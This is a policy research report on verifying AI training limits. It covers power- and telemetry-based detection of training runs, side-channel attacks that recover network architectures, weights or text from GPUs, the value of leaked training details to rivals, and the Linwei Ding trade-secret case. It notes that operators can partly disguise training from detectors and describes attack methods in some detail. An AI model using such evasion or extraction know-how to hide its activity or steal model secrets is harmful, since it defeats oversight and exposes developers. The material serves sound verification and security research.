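Research on identifying programs from their power use began before large language models. Administrators of scientific computers wanted to catch misuse, such as cryptocurrency mining on publicly funded machines. For *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), Copos and Peisert attached one power sensor to a rack of 36 servers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory between 2015 and 2017. They ran each of 12 benchmark programs 50 times and trained a classifier on the results. In tests where nobody tried to fool the classifier, up to 97% of its identifications were correct for some programs, and it found 95% of the runs.

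Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, released records of 3,430 jobs that trained 26 kinds of neural network, and asked researchers to identify the kind from about a minute of readings from seven chip counters. Their best classifier was correct 93% of the time on a minute from the middle of a job, but no more than 83% on the first minute. They suggest the first minute is harder to classify because loading data looks much the same for every network.

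For treaties, the more important question is whether a chip is training a model at all. Heim and colleagues were hopeful that cloud providers could answer it, but listed resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem. Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, about 117 chip-hours in total. There were 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, such as physics simulations and video rendering. They read the nine counters once a second and used a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, to label half-minute stretches of the readings. It distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and it also worked on types of chip that were missing from its training data.

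The classifier mistook about 3% of non-training work for training, so on a cluster of 16,384 chips that only served users, it might wrongly flag about 500 chips every half minute. A verifier could reduce these errors by combining results over time and across chips, especially since a large training run would use thousands of chips at once.

Gargiulo and Kulp obtained a similar result from electrical current alone. They made 930 five-second recordings of one H200, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models left out of its training data. Training was easiest to recognise by the brief, deep dip in power during the optimiser's update, which doesn't occur in inference. Every training recording contained at least one complete update. On a large cluster, a training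 step can last longer than five seconds, so the verifier would need longer recordings to be sure of capturing an update.

A probe on every chip is a lot to ask of an inspected party, and a facility meter would be much less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether it would be enough. They simulated a data centre in which either a large training run or a large inference job used 90% of the AI computing power, while four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. Their detector looks for the cadence of the large run:

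1. It cuts five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
2. For every piece, it measures how strongly each frequency stands out from the others.
3. It searches for a path through the pieces that follows strong frequencies, with a penalty for every jump from one frequency to another.
4. If the best path scores higher than 99% of the simulated cases without a large training run, the detector reports training.

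The detector needs to follow a path because a real run's cadence varies. One slow or overheated chip can delay all the others, sometimes for hours. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady cadence, but only 59% when the cadence drifted slightly. The path-following detector found at least 96% at every amount of drift in the study, provided the meter took at least two readings a second.

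These results come entirely from simulation. Ko and Zhu, who supplied the model of training power, could compare it with real facilities only in general terms because the detailed measurements are proprietary. The detector searches for cadences between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, but Llama 3's estimated step time corresponds to 0.16, which is below that range. Kimpson and colleagues say that a verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer pieces of the power trace. Large batches of inference and a chip's own power management can produce a regular rhythm, as well as training.

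An operator can disguise training from such detectors to some extent, but it pays for this with slower training or extra computing.

### From the kind of work to the recipe

A competitor would learn little from the label "training", since it already knows that AI companies train models, but it could learn more from the raw measurements behind the label. Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving because the counters give no direct access to weights, training data or hyperparameters. However, LLM-PowerTrace shows that batch size, sequence length and other hyperparameters affect the power that one of those counters measures. Another counter measures memory use, which may reflect the chip's share of the parameters and the optimiser's data. A verifier that received only the classifier's label would learn far less than one that received the measurements.

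There is reasonable evidence that measurements of single chips can identify particular models. Besides the MIT results, the 2025 survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* describes an attack that used rapid power readings to recognise model families and variants. But choosing among models an observer has already recorded is easier than working out an unknown design.

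There is less evidence about whole clusters. Utilities have measured what appears to be the cadence of AI training, and simulations suggest that a verifier could detect it reliably. None of the classification studies tests whether the model size, batch size or parallelism strategy of a large run can be recovered from its power use. This may be partly because facility measurements are proprietary. Companies and utilities that have the data could have tested more than they have published, so the lack of a public demonstration is only weak reassurance that these details can't be recovered.

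Single-chip experiments are also a poor guide to what a cluster would reveal. Kimpson and colleagues found that the rhythm of training changed the power draw of a fully loaded A100 by only about 0.4%, because a single chip doesn't have to wait for others. The rhythm should be much stronger on a cluster, but details that differ from chip to chip would be harder to distinguish in the cluster's total power draw.

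An inspected party that shares facility power data should expect the verifier to learn roughly when a large run started, stopped and restarted, and probably how long its steps took. The verifier may also be able to see the time between checkpoints. Counters from each chip could add the number of micro-batches per update and some signs of the parallelism strategy. To work out the model's size from this data, the verifier would also need a good guess at the batch size or another record. These studies offer no evidence that power data reveals the learning rate or the mixture of training text.

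### What a recorded signature would disclose

Verifiers could also record how a chip behaves during permitted work and later look for anything that differs, which doesn't require training a classifier on examples of forbidden work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work was idling, reading prompts and generating text. The system reduced each five-second stretch of current to 25 numbers, learned which combinations were normal for the declared work, and flagged the rest.

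The check flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training. In a day-long test, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The test was fairly easy in some respects, since the model had only 168 million parameters and the check ran on the same chip as the original recordings.

The recordings have to be complete and reliable. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of the chip's idle time. Other faults in the recordings made it miss hidden training. A verifier would therefore have good reason to demand recordings of every permitted workload and to watch closely while the operator made them.

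Signatures give the inspected party a new secret to protect because, unlike ordinary power traces, they are labeled with exactly what the chip was doing. A verifier that kept a signature could look for the same workload at other sites or on later visits. Inference signatures might show how quickly a company's software reads prompts and generates text, which matters commercially because faster software serves more users with the same chips. If the agreement allowed smaller training runs, their signatures could show the step time and the number of micro-batches per update.

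Updates to the signatures would also tell the verifier roughly when a company changed its model or made a major change to its software, possibly before the company had announced anything. The new version might no longer match the old recording, and the operator would then have to request a new recording before running it.

The verifier might not need to keep the full recordings. In Kimpson's experiment, five seconds of current contained about a million readings, but the detector used only 25 numbers, which didn't depend on the absolute strength of the signal. Those numbers still had to contain enough detail to distinguish the declared work from everything else, so they could also help someone recognise that work elsewhere.

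Baker and colleagues have suggested that the verifier record signatures of permitted work on its own hardware instead. It would then not need access to the operator's chips to make them. But if the signatures had to match a company's own model and software, the company would presumably have to give the verifier copies of both, which would reveal much more than a power trace.

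## How precisely have side channels recovered neural network architectures?

The studies of power and telemetry were mostly about identifying what kind of job a chip was running. Hardware security researchers have gone further. They measure some by-product of a chip's computation and try to work out the layers of the unknown neural network it is running, in order and with their dimensions. They usually assume that the person measuring wants to steal the design, such as a rogue employee or another customer on a shared cloud machine. But a verifier could apply the same methods to recordings it was entitled to make.

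Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018), in *CSI Neural Network*, used passive measurements such as power consumption and electromagnetic radiation to recover the number of layers in small networks, the number of neurons in each layer, the activation functions (simple non-linear operations between layers) and even the weights. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, note that such methods could need tens of thousands of recordings and costly equipment, and handled at most 23 layers. Maia's team targeted graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that runs most AI. They held a $3 magnetic sensor within millimetres of a GPU's power cable and reconstructed much deeper networks, each from a recording of a single batch of inputs.

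### From a signal to a list of layers

A GPU works through a network one operation at a time. It might perform a convolution, which slides small filters over an image, then an activation function, then a matrix multiplication. Many cores share each operation and wait for one another before starting the next, so the current drops briefly in between. Each type of operation also draws current in its own pattern. Maia and colleagues used these patterns as follows:

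1. They ran 500 known networks on their own GPU and recorded the signal, while software logged which operation was running at each moment. This gave them labelled examples.
2. They trained a recogniser, itself a neural network, to name the operation at every point of a new recording. Neighbouring points with the same name form a segment, and the order of the segments gives the order of the layers. The recogniser also takes context into account, since some operations usually follow others.
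3. Further networks estimated each layer's dimensions from the length and shape of its segment. A larger layer needs more arithmetic and usually takes longer.
4. These estimates contained errors and could contradict one another, so a solver looked for the whole numbers closest to them that fit together.

Suppose the estimates are 62 outputs for one layer and 66 inputs for the next. These numbers must be equal, so the solver would set both to 64, which minimizes the sum of the squared corrections.

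Convolutions have to satisfy a stricter condition. For an ordinary convolution,

output width = (input width + 2 × padding − filter width) / stride, rounded down, + 1

where padding is the border added to the image and stride is how far the filter moves each time. If the input is 224 wide, the output 112, the padding 3 and the stride 2, then the filter must be 7 or 8 wide. Designers nearly always choose odd widths, so the answer is 7, even if nobody could have read it from the signal. In a standard transformer, the same hidden width runs through the whole stack of layers. One number therefore has to fit dozens of segments, and random errors in the separate estimates should largely cancel out.

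Maia and colleagues tested the method on 64 networks that the recogniser had not seen. It classified 96.8% of the points correctly, and the estimates of the convolutions' dimensions were right 96% to 97% of the time. But the full sequence of operations was exactly right for only 40 of the 64 networks. Convolutions take so long that they made up three quarters of all the points, so the recogniser could score well overall while missing short operations. For example, it found only about half of the points that belonged to the sigmoid, a common activation function.

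The edit distance is a more useful measure. It is the number of operations somebody would have to add, delete or rename to correct the reconstruction, divided by the number in the real network. Maia and colleagues' average was 0.118, or one correction for every eight or nine operations. Many of these mistakes did little harm. When the team trained its reconstructions of seven well-known image classifiers from scratch, they were about as accurate as the originals.

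### Four recent attacks

Later researchers have tried to measure from farther away or without special equipment. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng et al., 2026) presents ModelSpy, a system that picks up a GPU's radio emissions. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov et al., 2026) also used radiation measurements, but mainly to recover the weights. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla et al., 2025) used the power and temperature readings that any user of a GPU can request. *InferNet* (Anwar, O'Brien Weiss et al., 2026) used a summary of the functions that a GPU had run.

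| Study | Distance or access | Hardware | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues (ModelSpy) | Antenna 1 m away in the main test, at most about 6 m | Five consumer GPUs | Named 97.6% of the signal correctly and got 94.0% of layer dimensions and similar settings right |
| Horvath and colleagues (Kraken), close range | Probe directly over the exposed chip | Small embedded GPU | Recovered all 288 weights in one layer of a tiny network |
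| Horvath and colleagues (Kraken), long range | Antenna 1 m away, behind glass | One consumer GPU | Found faint traces of single weights in a language model |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues (Energon) | Ordinary user account on a shared GPU | Data-centre GPU (A40) | Identified the family of a known language model 89% of the time on average |
| Anwar and colleagues (InferNet) | User account that can run a profiler | Data-centre GPU and workstation GPU | Identified up to 100% of models from a list of 90 |

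These percentages are not comparable. ModelSpy reconstructs networks it has never seen, as long as they use familiar layer types. Energon and InferNet only choose from a list of known possibilities. Kraken looks for individual numbers inside a model whose design the attacker already knows.

### Listening from across the room

GPU components constantly emit radio waves. Traffic between the processor and its memory makes these waves stronger or weaker. Different layers use memory differently, so the signal's strength changes as the network runs one layer after another. Xiao and colleagues' antenna and receiver fit in a backpack, and an average recording lasted 0.12 seconds.

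Their main difficulty was getting enough labelled examples, because somebody has to match each radio recording to the operations that produced it. They therefore trained their recogniser mostly on memory-traffic logs of 2,300 networks, which they collected on their own machines and labelled automatically. Radio recordings of another 260 networks were enough to adapt the recogniser to real signals, and the team tested it on 260 more that were not in the training data.

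ModelSpy achieved its best accuracy with the antenna one metre away, although the paper's abstract mentions that accuracy in the same sentence as the six-metre range. The team also tested other distances on one of the five GPUs. At five metres, ModelSpy labelled about 87% of the signal correctly and got 82% of the dimensions right, but at seven metres it labelled only 42% of the signal correctly. Walls mattered less than distance, and ModelSpy still labelled 96% of the signal correctly through concrete.

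ModelSpy's average edit distance was 0.14. It was 0.09 for variants of BERT, an early transformer that reads text, and 0.20 for variants of a very deep image classifier. The regular structure of transformers may make them easier to reconstruct. Xiao and colleagues also recorded a Llama model and saw a pattern in its signal, but they do not report reconstructing its architecture.

The system was much less reliable on hardware or software missing from its training data. When the team trained it on one generation of GPU and tested it on another, the share of the signal it named correctly fell to about 70%. The share fell to 67% when the training networks ran on one software package, PyTorch, and the test networks on another, TensorFlow. Including both packages in the training data raised the share to 95% or more. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that types of layer missing from the training data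 would be hard to identify.

### Looking for the weights

Someone who sees only power readings or logs normally can't recover a model's weights. Horvath and colleagues showed that weights slightly affect a chip's electromagnetic radiation, because the energy needed to switch a circuit depends slightly on the numbers it processes. An attacker can guess a weight, calculate how much switching that guess would cause for many known inputs, and compare the results with the recorded radiation. The guess that fits best is probably right.

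At close range, this worked on tensor cores, the parts of a modern GPU that do most of the matrix arithmetic. The target network had only two layers, and the researchers chose its inputs to make the task easier. Recovering a weight typically took 100,000 to 300,000 recordings, though the team needed only about 10,000 for one weight after combining several parts of each recording.

Horvath and colleagues also tried to recover weights at long range from a Llama model with one billion parameters. They made two million recordings through glass and assumed they already knew seven of the eight weights that affected each measured value. Among 5,106 candidates for the eighth, the correct value ranked first for a weight in one of the model's matrices, fifth for a weight in another and twelfth for a weight in a third. They say that exploiting this leak is "not yet practical". Other facts, such as the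 number of tokens the model generated, were far easier to see.

Weights should be even harder to recover during training, because the attack combines huge numbers of recordings made with the same weights, and a training run changes them at every step. A deployed model has fixed weights, so an inference site would be the more natural target.

### Readings that software can request

Chaudhuri and colleagues took their measurements without touching the hardware. They assumed that a cloud provider divides one GPU among several customers and gives each one separate memory and processor cores. The power and temperature sensors still measure the whole chip, and reading them requires no special privileges. The team recorded power and temperature about seven times a second for two minutes while a transformer ran.

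This is enough to recognise a transformer but not to trace its layers. Chaudhuri and colleagues used eight published language models from four families. Given the family, their classifier identified the number of layers or attention heads with 100% accuracy. But this test covered only two families, one with two models and the other with four, so the classifier had few options. Accuracy was still at least 96% in a slightly harder test with nine of the team's own models. In both tests, the test recordings came from the same models as the training recordings. More impressively, the classifier still identified the right family about 89% of the time when a second program was running on the GPU.

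When the team reported the problem, Nvidia replied that customers should disable telemetry for more security-sensitive uses. This advice is a problem for arms control because some verification proposals, such as Rahman and Tajdari's training detector, rely on the same readings.

Anwar and colleagues used a richer source, Nvidia's older profiling tool, which can list every function that a GPU ran, how often it ran and how long it took. A function's name often includes the size of the blocks into which it divides a matrix, and the software chooses different functions for layers of different types and sizes. The list can therefore identify an architecture even though it doesn't show the order in which the functions ran. Three measurements from the list were enough for several classifiers to reach about 100% accuracy, and most needed only one example of each architecture.

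Anwar and colleagues got much worse results when they gave classifiers only summary figures for power, temperature, clock speeds and similar quantities, without the function names. The best of these classifiers was right 61% of the time for 60 architectures, where guessing would be right less than 2% of the time. The researchers suspect that such classifiers partly learn the conditions on a particular machine. Even with the function data, the best accuracy fell to between 71% and 75% on a different GPU, and to between 58% and 64% with different software. As with ModelSpy, training on both software packages fixed the drop caused by different software.

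Newer Nvidia tools restrict profiling to administrators by default, and Anwar and colleagues do not claim that every cloud provider leaves it open to other users. An inspected party could still voluntarily hand over a profile to prove that a declared job ran. The profile would contain no weights, code or data, but its function names would give a verifier strong evidence about the architecture and could identify a published design outright.

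Traffic between GPUs can also reveal which program is running. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) distinguished 18 applications, including several deep-learning programs, by the traffic on the fast links inside a server. They scored up to 97.8% on a measure that combines missed cases and false matches. They tested two generations of Nvidia GPUs, both older than the A100, and left newer links for later work.

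### Text from a model's choice of experts

A mixture-of-experts model can leak the text it processes through its choice of experts. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model that sends every token to 4 of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts from 32, so each layer's choice gives up to about 15 bits of information, and 18 bits are enough to identify one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088. Much of the information overlaps between layers, but a trained decoder still recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. Random errors in the records lowered this figure but did not eliminate the leak. Nuriyev and Kulp assumed that the attacker already had a full record of the choices, and did not test how to obtain one. In an inspection of a system with experts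 on different chips, a record of each token's route might reveal the text, which message sizes alone cannot. Ordinary flow records of a training run would probably not be detailed enough.

Power readings may also leak facts about users. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary account to read the total power of a shared A100 while a model answered public questions. The model had earlier processed texts by synthetic authors, and the researchers could infer those authors' ages from the power readings better than a simple baseline. They needed repeated requests and reference measurements, which a passive inspector would not normally have.

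### What changes on an inspected training cluster

Nearly all of these attacks observed inference, and none targeted a large training run. Maia and colleagues suggest that an attacker could separate out the forward passes of a training run and analyse them in the same way, but they did not try it. One earlier attack, Leaky DNN, observed training. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), it inferred the types and order of layers from delays that arise when a GPU switches between users. Large training runs normally don't share chips with other users, so this signal would be absent.

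How often the verifier takes a reading probably matters most. The largest Llama 3 model has about 3.2 billion parameters per layer, and eight chips share each layer. If every chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a forward pass of 8,192 tokens through one layer takes about

2 × 3.2 × 10^9 × 8,192 / (8 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 0.016 seconds

Telemetry at one reading per second would average over about 60 such passes, and Energon's seven readings per second would average over about nine. Neither could show the boundaries between layers, although the overall level might still help to recognise a known model. Maia's sensor, at 47,000 readings per second, would take about 770 readings during each pass. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe, also on a power cable, sampled about 200 times faster than Maia's.

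Splitting the model across chips makes reconstruction harder but not impossible. A sensor on one of Llama 3's chips would observe only about eight of the model's 126 layers, and an eighth of the arithmetic in each. A verifier with flow records can probably work out the parallelism strategy and scale up its measurements. Since the layers of a transformer like Llama 3 are nearly identical, a few may reveal the dimensions of the rest.

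Eavesdropping from a distance looks much less promising. An antenna in a data hall would pick up signals from thousands of chips, many working on different parts of the model. Xiao and colleagues left even a handful of GPUs to future work, and suggest that an attacker would need several antennas. Horvath and colleagues add that metal shielding would stop the leak at long range. Neither problem affects a sensor on the power cable. Maia and colleagues could record one GPU among several, provided the cables were more than 7 millimetres apart.

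Unusual designs would be harder to reconstruct, and they are the ones a rival would most like to see. A recogniser can identify only the operations in its training data. If a developer invented a new form of attention, the recogniser would probably label it as the most similar operation it had been trained on. Leading developers also write some of their own GPU functions and merge several operations into one for speed. Maia and colleagues recommend non-standard software as a defence, because an attacker would have no examples of its signals. The attack therefore works best on standard designs, whose general form an outsider could have guessed anyway. It might still show that a segment of the signal matched nothing familiar, and how long that segment took.

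An inspector would also have several advantages over a thief. One is that the chip inventory lists the exact type of GPU, so the inspector can buy a GPU of that type to produce training examples. It doesn't have to be the same unit. When Maia and colleagues trained on one GTX 1080 and tested on another, they still labeled 94.5% of the points correctly.

The inspector also has far more time to record. ModelSpy used a fraction of a second of signal, while a training run repeats almost the same step for weeks. Averaging n aligned recordings reduces random noise by a factor of √n, so averaging 10,000 steps would make the noise 100 times smaller. At 6.2 seconds per step, recording them would take about 17 hours. Averaging could reveal short operations that were too faint to detect in a single recording, but it would not remove errors that repeat at every step, such as those caused by two operations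 that always overlap.

Finally, the inspected party might supply the labelled examples itself. Signatures of permitted workloads, like those Kimpson tested, come with labels for whole jobs, which would be enough for the kind of recognition Energon performs. Dividing a signal into layers requires labels that show what the chip was doing at each moment. An operator's own profiler can produce these, so a timed profile from the same run would be much more useful to the verifier's engineers than the power trace alone.

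## Which of these facts would help a rival?

An inspector's notes could help two kinds of rival. A competing AI company would use them to build better models for less money. A rival government might pass them to its own companies, but it would also want to know what the other country is about to train and how much more that country could train in a crisis. No public study seems to have estimated the value of any of these facts, so the ranking below is a judgement about what each rival could do with them.

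| Fact | Rank for a competing company | Rank for a rival state | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and hyperparameters | 1 | 3 | Saves research |
| Total compute and timing of runs | 2 | 1 | Gives warning of the next model |
| Parallelism strategy | 3 | 4 | Saves some engineering |
| Outages and spare capacity | 4 | 2 | Shows how much computing a country could mobilise |

### What a rival could do with each fact

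A rival would gain most from the architecture and hyperparameters, because it would otherwise have to do the research behind them itself. For Beam, that research included Reflection's whole ladder of test models. The design of the large run gives a strong hint about which tests succeeded, since few developers would use a whole cluster for weeks on an idea that had failed. These details are more valuable when the design is unusual. A competent rival would learn almost nothing from a width of 16,384, but evidence that a leading developer had replaced ordinary attention could redirect a research team.

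Total compute and timing would help a company plan its own releases and spending, and would give a government strategic warning. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance, so that both keep developing AI but neither surprises the other. Disclosing a run's date would then hardly be a leak, because both countries would have agreed to share it. Daley adds that a country in the lead might not want this bargain if it expected a large enough lead to become permanent, because warning its rival would weaken its advantage.

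Outages and spare capacity matter less to a company, but they show a government what its opponent could do at short notice. Suppose the records showed that a country had 30,000 idle H100s. At the speed Meta achieved, those chips could perform all of Llama 3's training computation in about 37 days without interrupting any existing job. A rival could also use failure rates to estimate the largest run that the country could sustain. Meta had one unexpected interruption per 2,100 chip-days, and at that rate a run on 100,000 chips would stop every half hour. Daley adds that a monitor might learn about bottlenecks and which facilities do national-security work.

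A rival can find a good parallelism strategy by trial and error, so learning another lab's strategy is worth less than its prominence in the traffic studies might suggest. The simplified example with 16,384 chips had 28 possible combinations. Testing each for ten minutes on the whole cluster would take about 76,000 chip-hours, or 0.3% of Llama 3's full compute budget. A mixture-of-experts model has more options, but engineers can rule out many of them without testing. The best choice also depends on the network, so a rival with different hardware couldn't simply copy it.

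### Why the loss might be small

Some developers publish most of this information. Meta disclosed Llama 3's dimensions, batch sizes, peak learning rate, parallelism strategy and failures. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, released in late 2024, was similarly detailed, and Reflection described Beam at length in 2026. After a model's release, an inspector at one of these companies would mostly find facts that its rivals had already read.

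Recipes also go out of date. Beam, which came two years after Llama 3, is a mixture-of-experts model and was trained on about 26 times as many tokens per active parameter. A rival who had secretly obtained Llama 3's settings would have had an advantage for a while, but those settings would have been a poor guide to building Beam.

A description of a technique also doesn't give a rival the skill to carry it out. Reflection's utilisation with Beam was less than half of Meta's with Llama 3, although Meta had explained its methods two years earlier. The comparison is rough, because the chips and models differed and restarts lowered Reflection's figure, but it suggests that a lot of engineering remains even when the methods are published.

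Rivals have other sources as well. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers might infer a model's hidden width from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. A rival with that access would not need message sizes to find the width. Rivals can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A company that can acquire abilities this way has less need to know how the original developer arranged its chips.

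### Why it might be large

The companies with the strongest models tend to withhold the facts in the table. OpenAI set the pattern in March 2023, when it omitted GPT-4's size, architecture, hardware, training compute and training method from its technical report, citing competition and safety. The gaps that Avesani and colleagues noted in technical reports suggest that companies were still withholding such facts in 2026. Even outside experts who test models for dangerous abilities often receive little technical information, and Charnock and colleagues warn that giving them more could expose design and training choices to competitors.

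This secrecy is only moderate evidence that the facts are valuable. A company that sells access to a closed model gains little by publishing its batch size, so it might keep it secret even if the number would barely help a rival. Meta and DeepSeek had more to gain from openness because they wanted other people to build on their models.

A better argument is that this information can spare a rival some failed experiments. Suppose ten designs look equally promising and exactly one works. A laboratory that tests them one at a time, in random order, will need 5.5 tests on average to find it. A laboratory that has seen a competitor train a large model with the successful design needs only one, to confirm the result on its own data. In practice, several designs may work and laboratories test many at once, but a rival can still skip some of the failures. Even without the exact settings, knowing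 that a well-informed competitor committed a whole cluster to an approach may be enough for this.

Inspectors might also pick up some know-how that documents leave out. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators who work for several AI companies could unintentionally carry tacit knowledge from one to another. An inspector who spent months at a data centre and asked engineers to explain every gap in the log would have similar opportunities. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage such risks with access controls and confidentiality agreements. However, a foreign government's inspector would be harder to hold to an agreement than a contractor.

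An inspected developer therefore probably loses most when its design is unpublished and its rival already has the chips and engineers to copy it. The leading American and Chinese developers are roughly in that position. A rival far behind would probably learn more from published reports than from an inspection.

### Google's files in court

The American prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, tested whether the design of AI infrastructure can be a trade secret. Ding worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that he copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. By then he had founded Zhisuan, a company in China that planned to develop software for managing AI clusters.

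The indictment sorts the trade secrets into seven categories. Four cover hardware: the components of Google's AI chip, the TPU; the machines and systems built from TPUs; Google's systems for GPUs; and a chip in its network cards. The other three cover software, including the programs that connect thousands of chips and allocate them to jobs. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the U.S. Department of Justice's January 2026 announcement of the verdict, describes the files in much the same way. None of the categories covers model architecture, hyperparameters, or logs and telemetry from training runs.

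Of the records a verifier might request, the wiring plan is most like what Ding took, because how chips connect is part of a system's design. Two categories also cover details of how Google's systems perform and operate, which might include some utilisation measurements. A scheduler log is less similar because it lists what a scheduler did, while Google's documents explained how to build one.

A trade secret has to be secret, its owner has to take reasonable steps to protect it, and it must have economic value because it is secret. Ding's lawyers argued that the files failed on all three counts. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), they said in their opening statement that Google's patents had already disclosed much of the technology, and they compared the files to one piece of a complex puzzle. In their view, the value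 came from the billions of dollars Google had invested. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports a defence expert's testimony that nobody could replicate Google's technology from the files.

Prosecutors replied that the files would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google more than ten years. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) also reports the defence's point that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents. The jury still convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

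Only the theft convictions still stand. In August 2026 the judge acquitted Ding of espionage, finding too little evidence that he meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that the judge found enough evidence to support the theft verdict. Ding was sentenced in September, and Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the sentence at one year minus a day. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned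 over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The theft verdict supports developers who say that cluster designs are valuable secrets, but it doesn't show how valuable they are. Ding's lawyers said that he never used the files, so there is no rival supercomputer to show how much time the files would have saved. The case is even weaker evidence about the value of a training run's records, which were not among the files.

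### When the answer is also the secret

Governments have a further reason to worry about inspections, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use to explain why arms control is so rare. As Daley summarises their argument, a state needs to see enough of its adversary's activities to judge whether it is complying. But access of that kind can also reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. One way to write the condition for an agreement is

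access needed to detect cheating ≤ access the inspected state can safely allow

If the left side is larger, no inspection scheme will satisfy both states, even if both would be better off with the limit. The problem is worst when outside monitoring isn't enough and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side.

Daley gives an example from 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed on-site inspections, which also created opportunities for spying. The United States asked for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union had offered three. They disagreed about other things too, but the treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspections.

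The condition is harder to meet for some technologies than for others. Daley cites Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI data centres fall somewhere in between, because they are large and use a conspicuous amount of power, but the same chips may serve both paying customers and an intelligence agency.

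Coe and Vaynman's argument is about weaknesses that matter in a conflict, so it applies most directly to outages, bottlenecks and spare capacity. A leaked learning rate wouldn't make a country easier to attack. It would harm the country's security only if it helped a rival catch up and the lead in AI was important to that security, as many officials on both sides probably believe it is.

The trade-off is worst when the same measurement contains both the secret and the evidence of compliance. Total compute is the clearest case, because the numbers used to calculate it also reveal the run's scale, its dates and how efficiently it used the hardware. Outage records are nearly as bad, because compute accounting has to include crashes and idle time. If the operator deleted those hours from the log, they would look like time a secret job could have used.

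The architecture and hyperparameters are easier to separate from what a verifier needs to know. A verifier can check a compute limit without knowing a model's width or number of experts. Those facts leak because the flow records and power traces that might support the check contain more information than it requires. The parallelism strategy is similar, but it would be harder to protect under an agreement that banned training at a particular site, because the traffic patterns that reveal training also reveal how the developer divided the model.

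So most of the facts that a company would most like to hide are by-products of verification, but inspectors need the facts that matter most to a state in order to check a compute limit. This would change if an agreement instead restricted the links between groups of chips, as in Scher and Thiergart's example with groups of 128, because much of the evidence would then be in the wiring. Inspectors would learn how the inspected party had designed its network, which the Ding verdict suggests can be a trade secret, but they would have less need for the dates of its training runs or a record of its idle chips.

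## How far do redaction, coarsening and noise limit what can be inferred?

An inspected operator can hide some of its secrets without withholding its records. It can delete fields (redaction), report values less precisely (coarsening) or add random errors (noise). Each method also removes evidence, and if the operator removes too much, the verifier can no longer answer its question. The last column of this table gives a judgement for each record, since no public study seems to have tested records altered in these ways in an inspection.

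| Record | Treaty question | Secret it also carries | Coarsest version that still answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Does the site have more chips than the agreement allows, or undeclared ones? | Spare capacity and purchasing plans | Number of chips of each type, with serial numbers for a random sample |
| Scheduler log | Did any run exceed the compute limit? | Test models, sweeps, failures and dates | Chip type and chip-hours of each large run, including restarts, and one total for all small jobs |
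| Wiring plan | Could these chips carry out a large training run? | Network design and the expected size of future jobs | Size of the largest well-connected group of chips, and the bandwidth out of it |
| Network flows | Were chips training when the operator declared them to be serving users? | Parallelism strategy, and perhaps the model's width and parameter count | Whether traffic out of each group stayed below a cap, if the agreement sets one; otherwise a label, "training" or "not training" |
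| Chip telemetry | Does the declared job match what the hardware did? | Batch settings and clues to the model's size | The same label for each chip |
| Facility power | Is the site about as busy as its owner declares? | Step time, checkpoints and restarts | Energy used per hour |

### Deleting names

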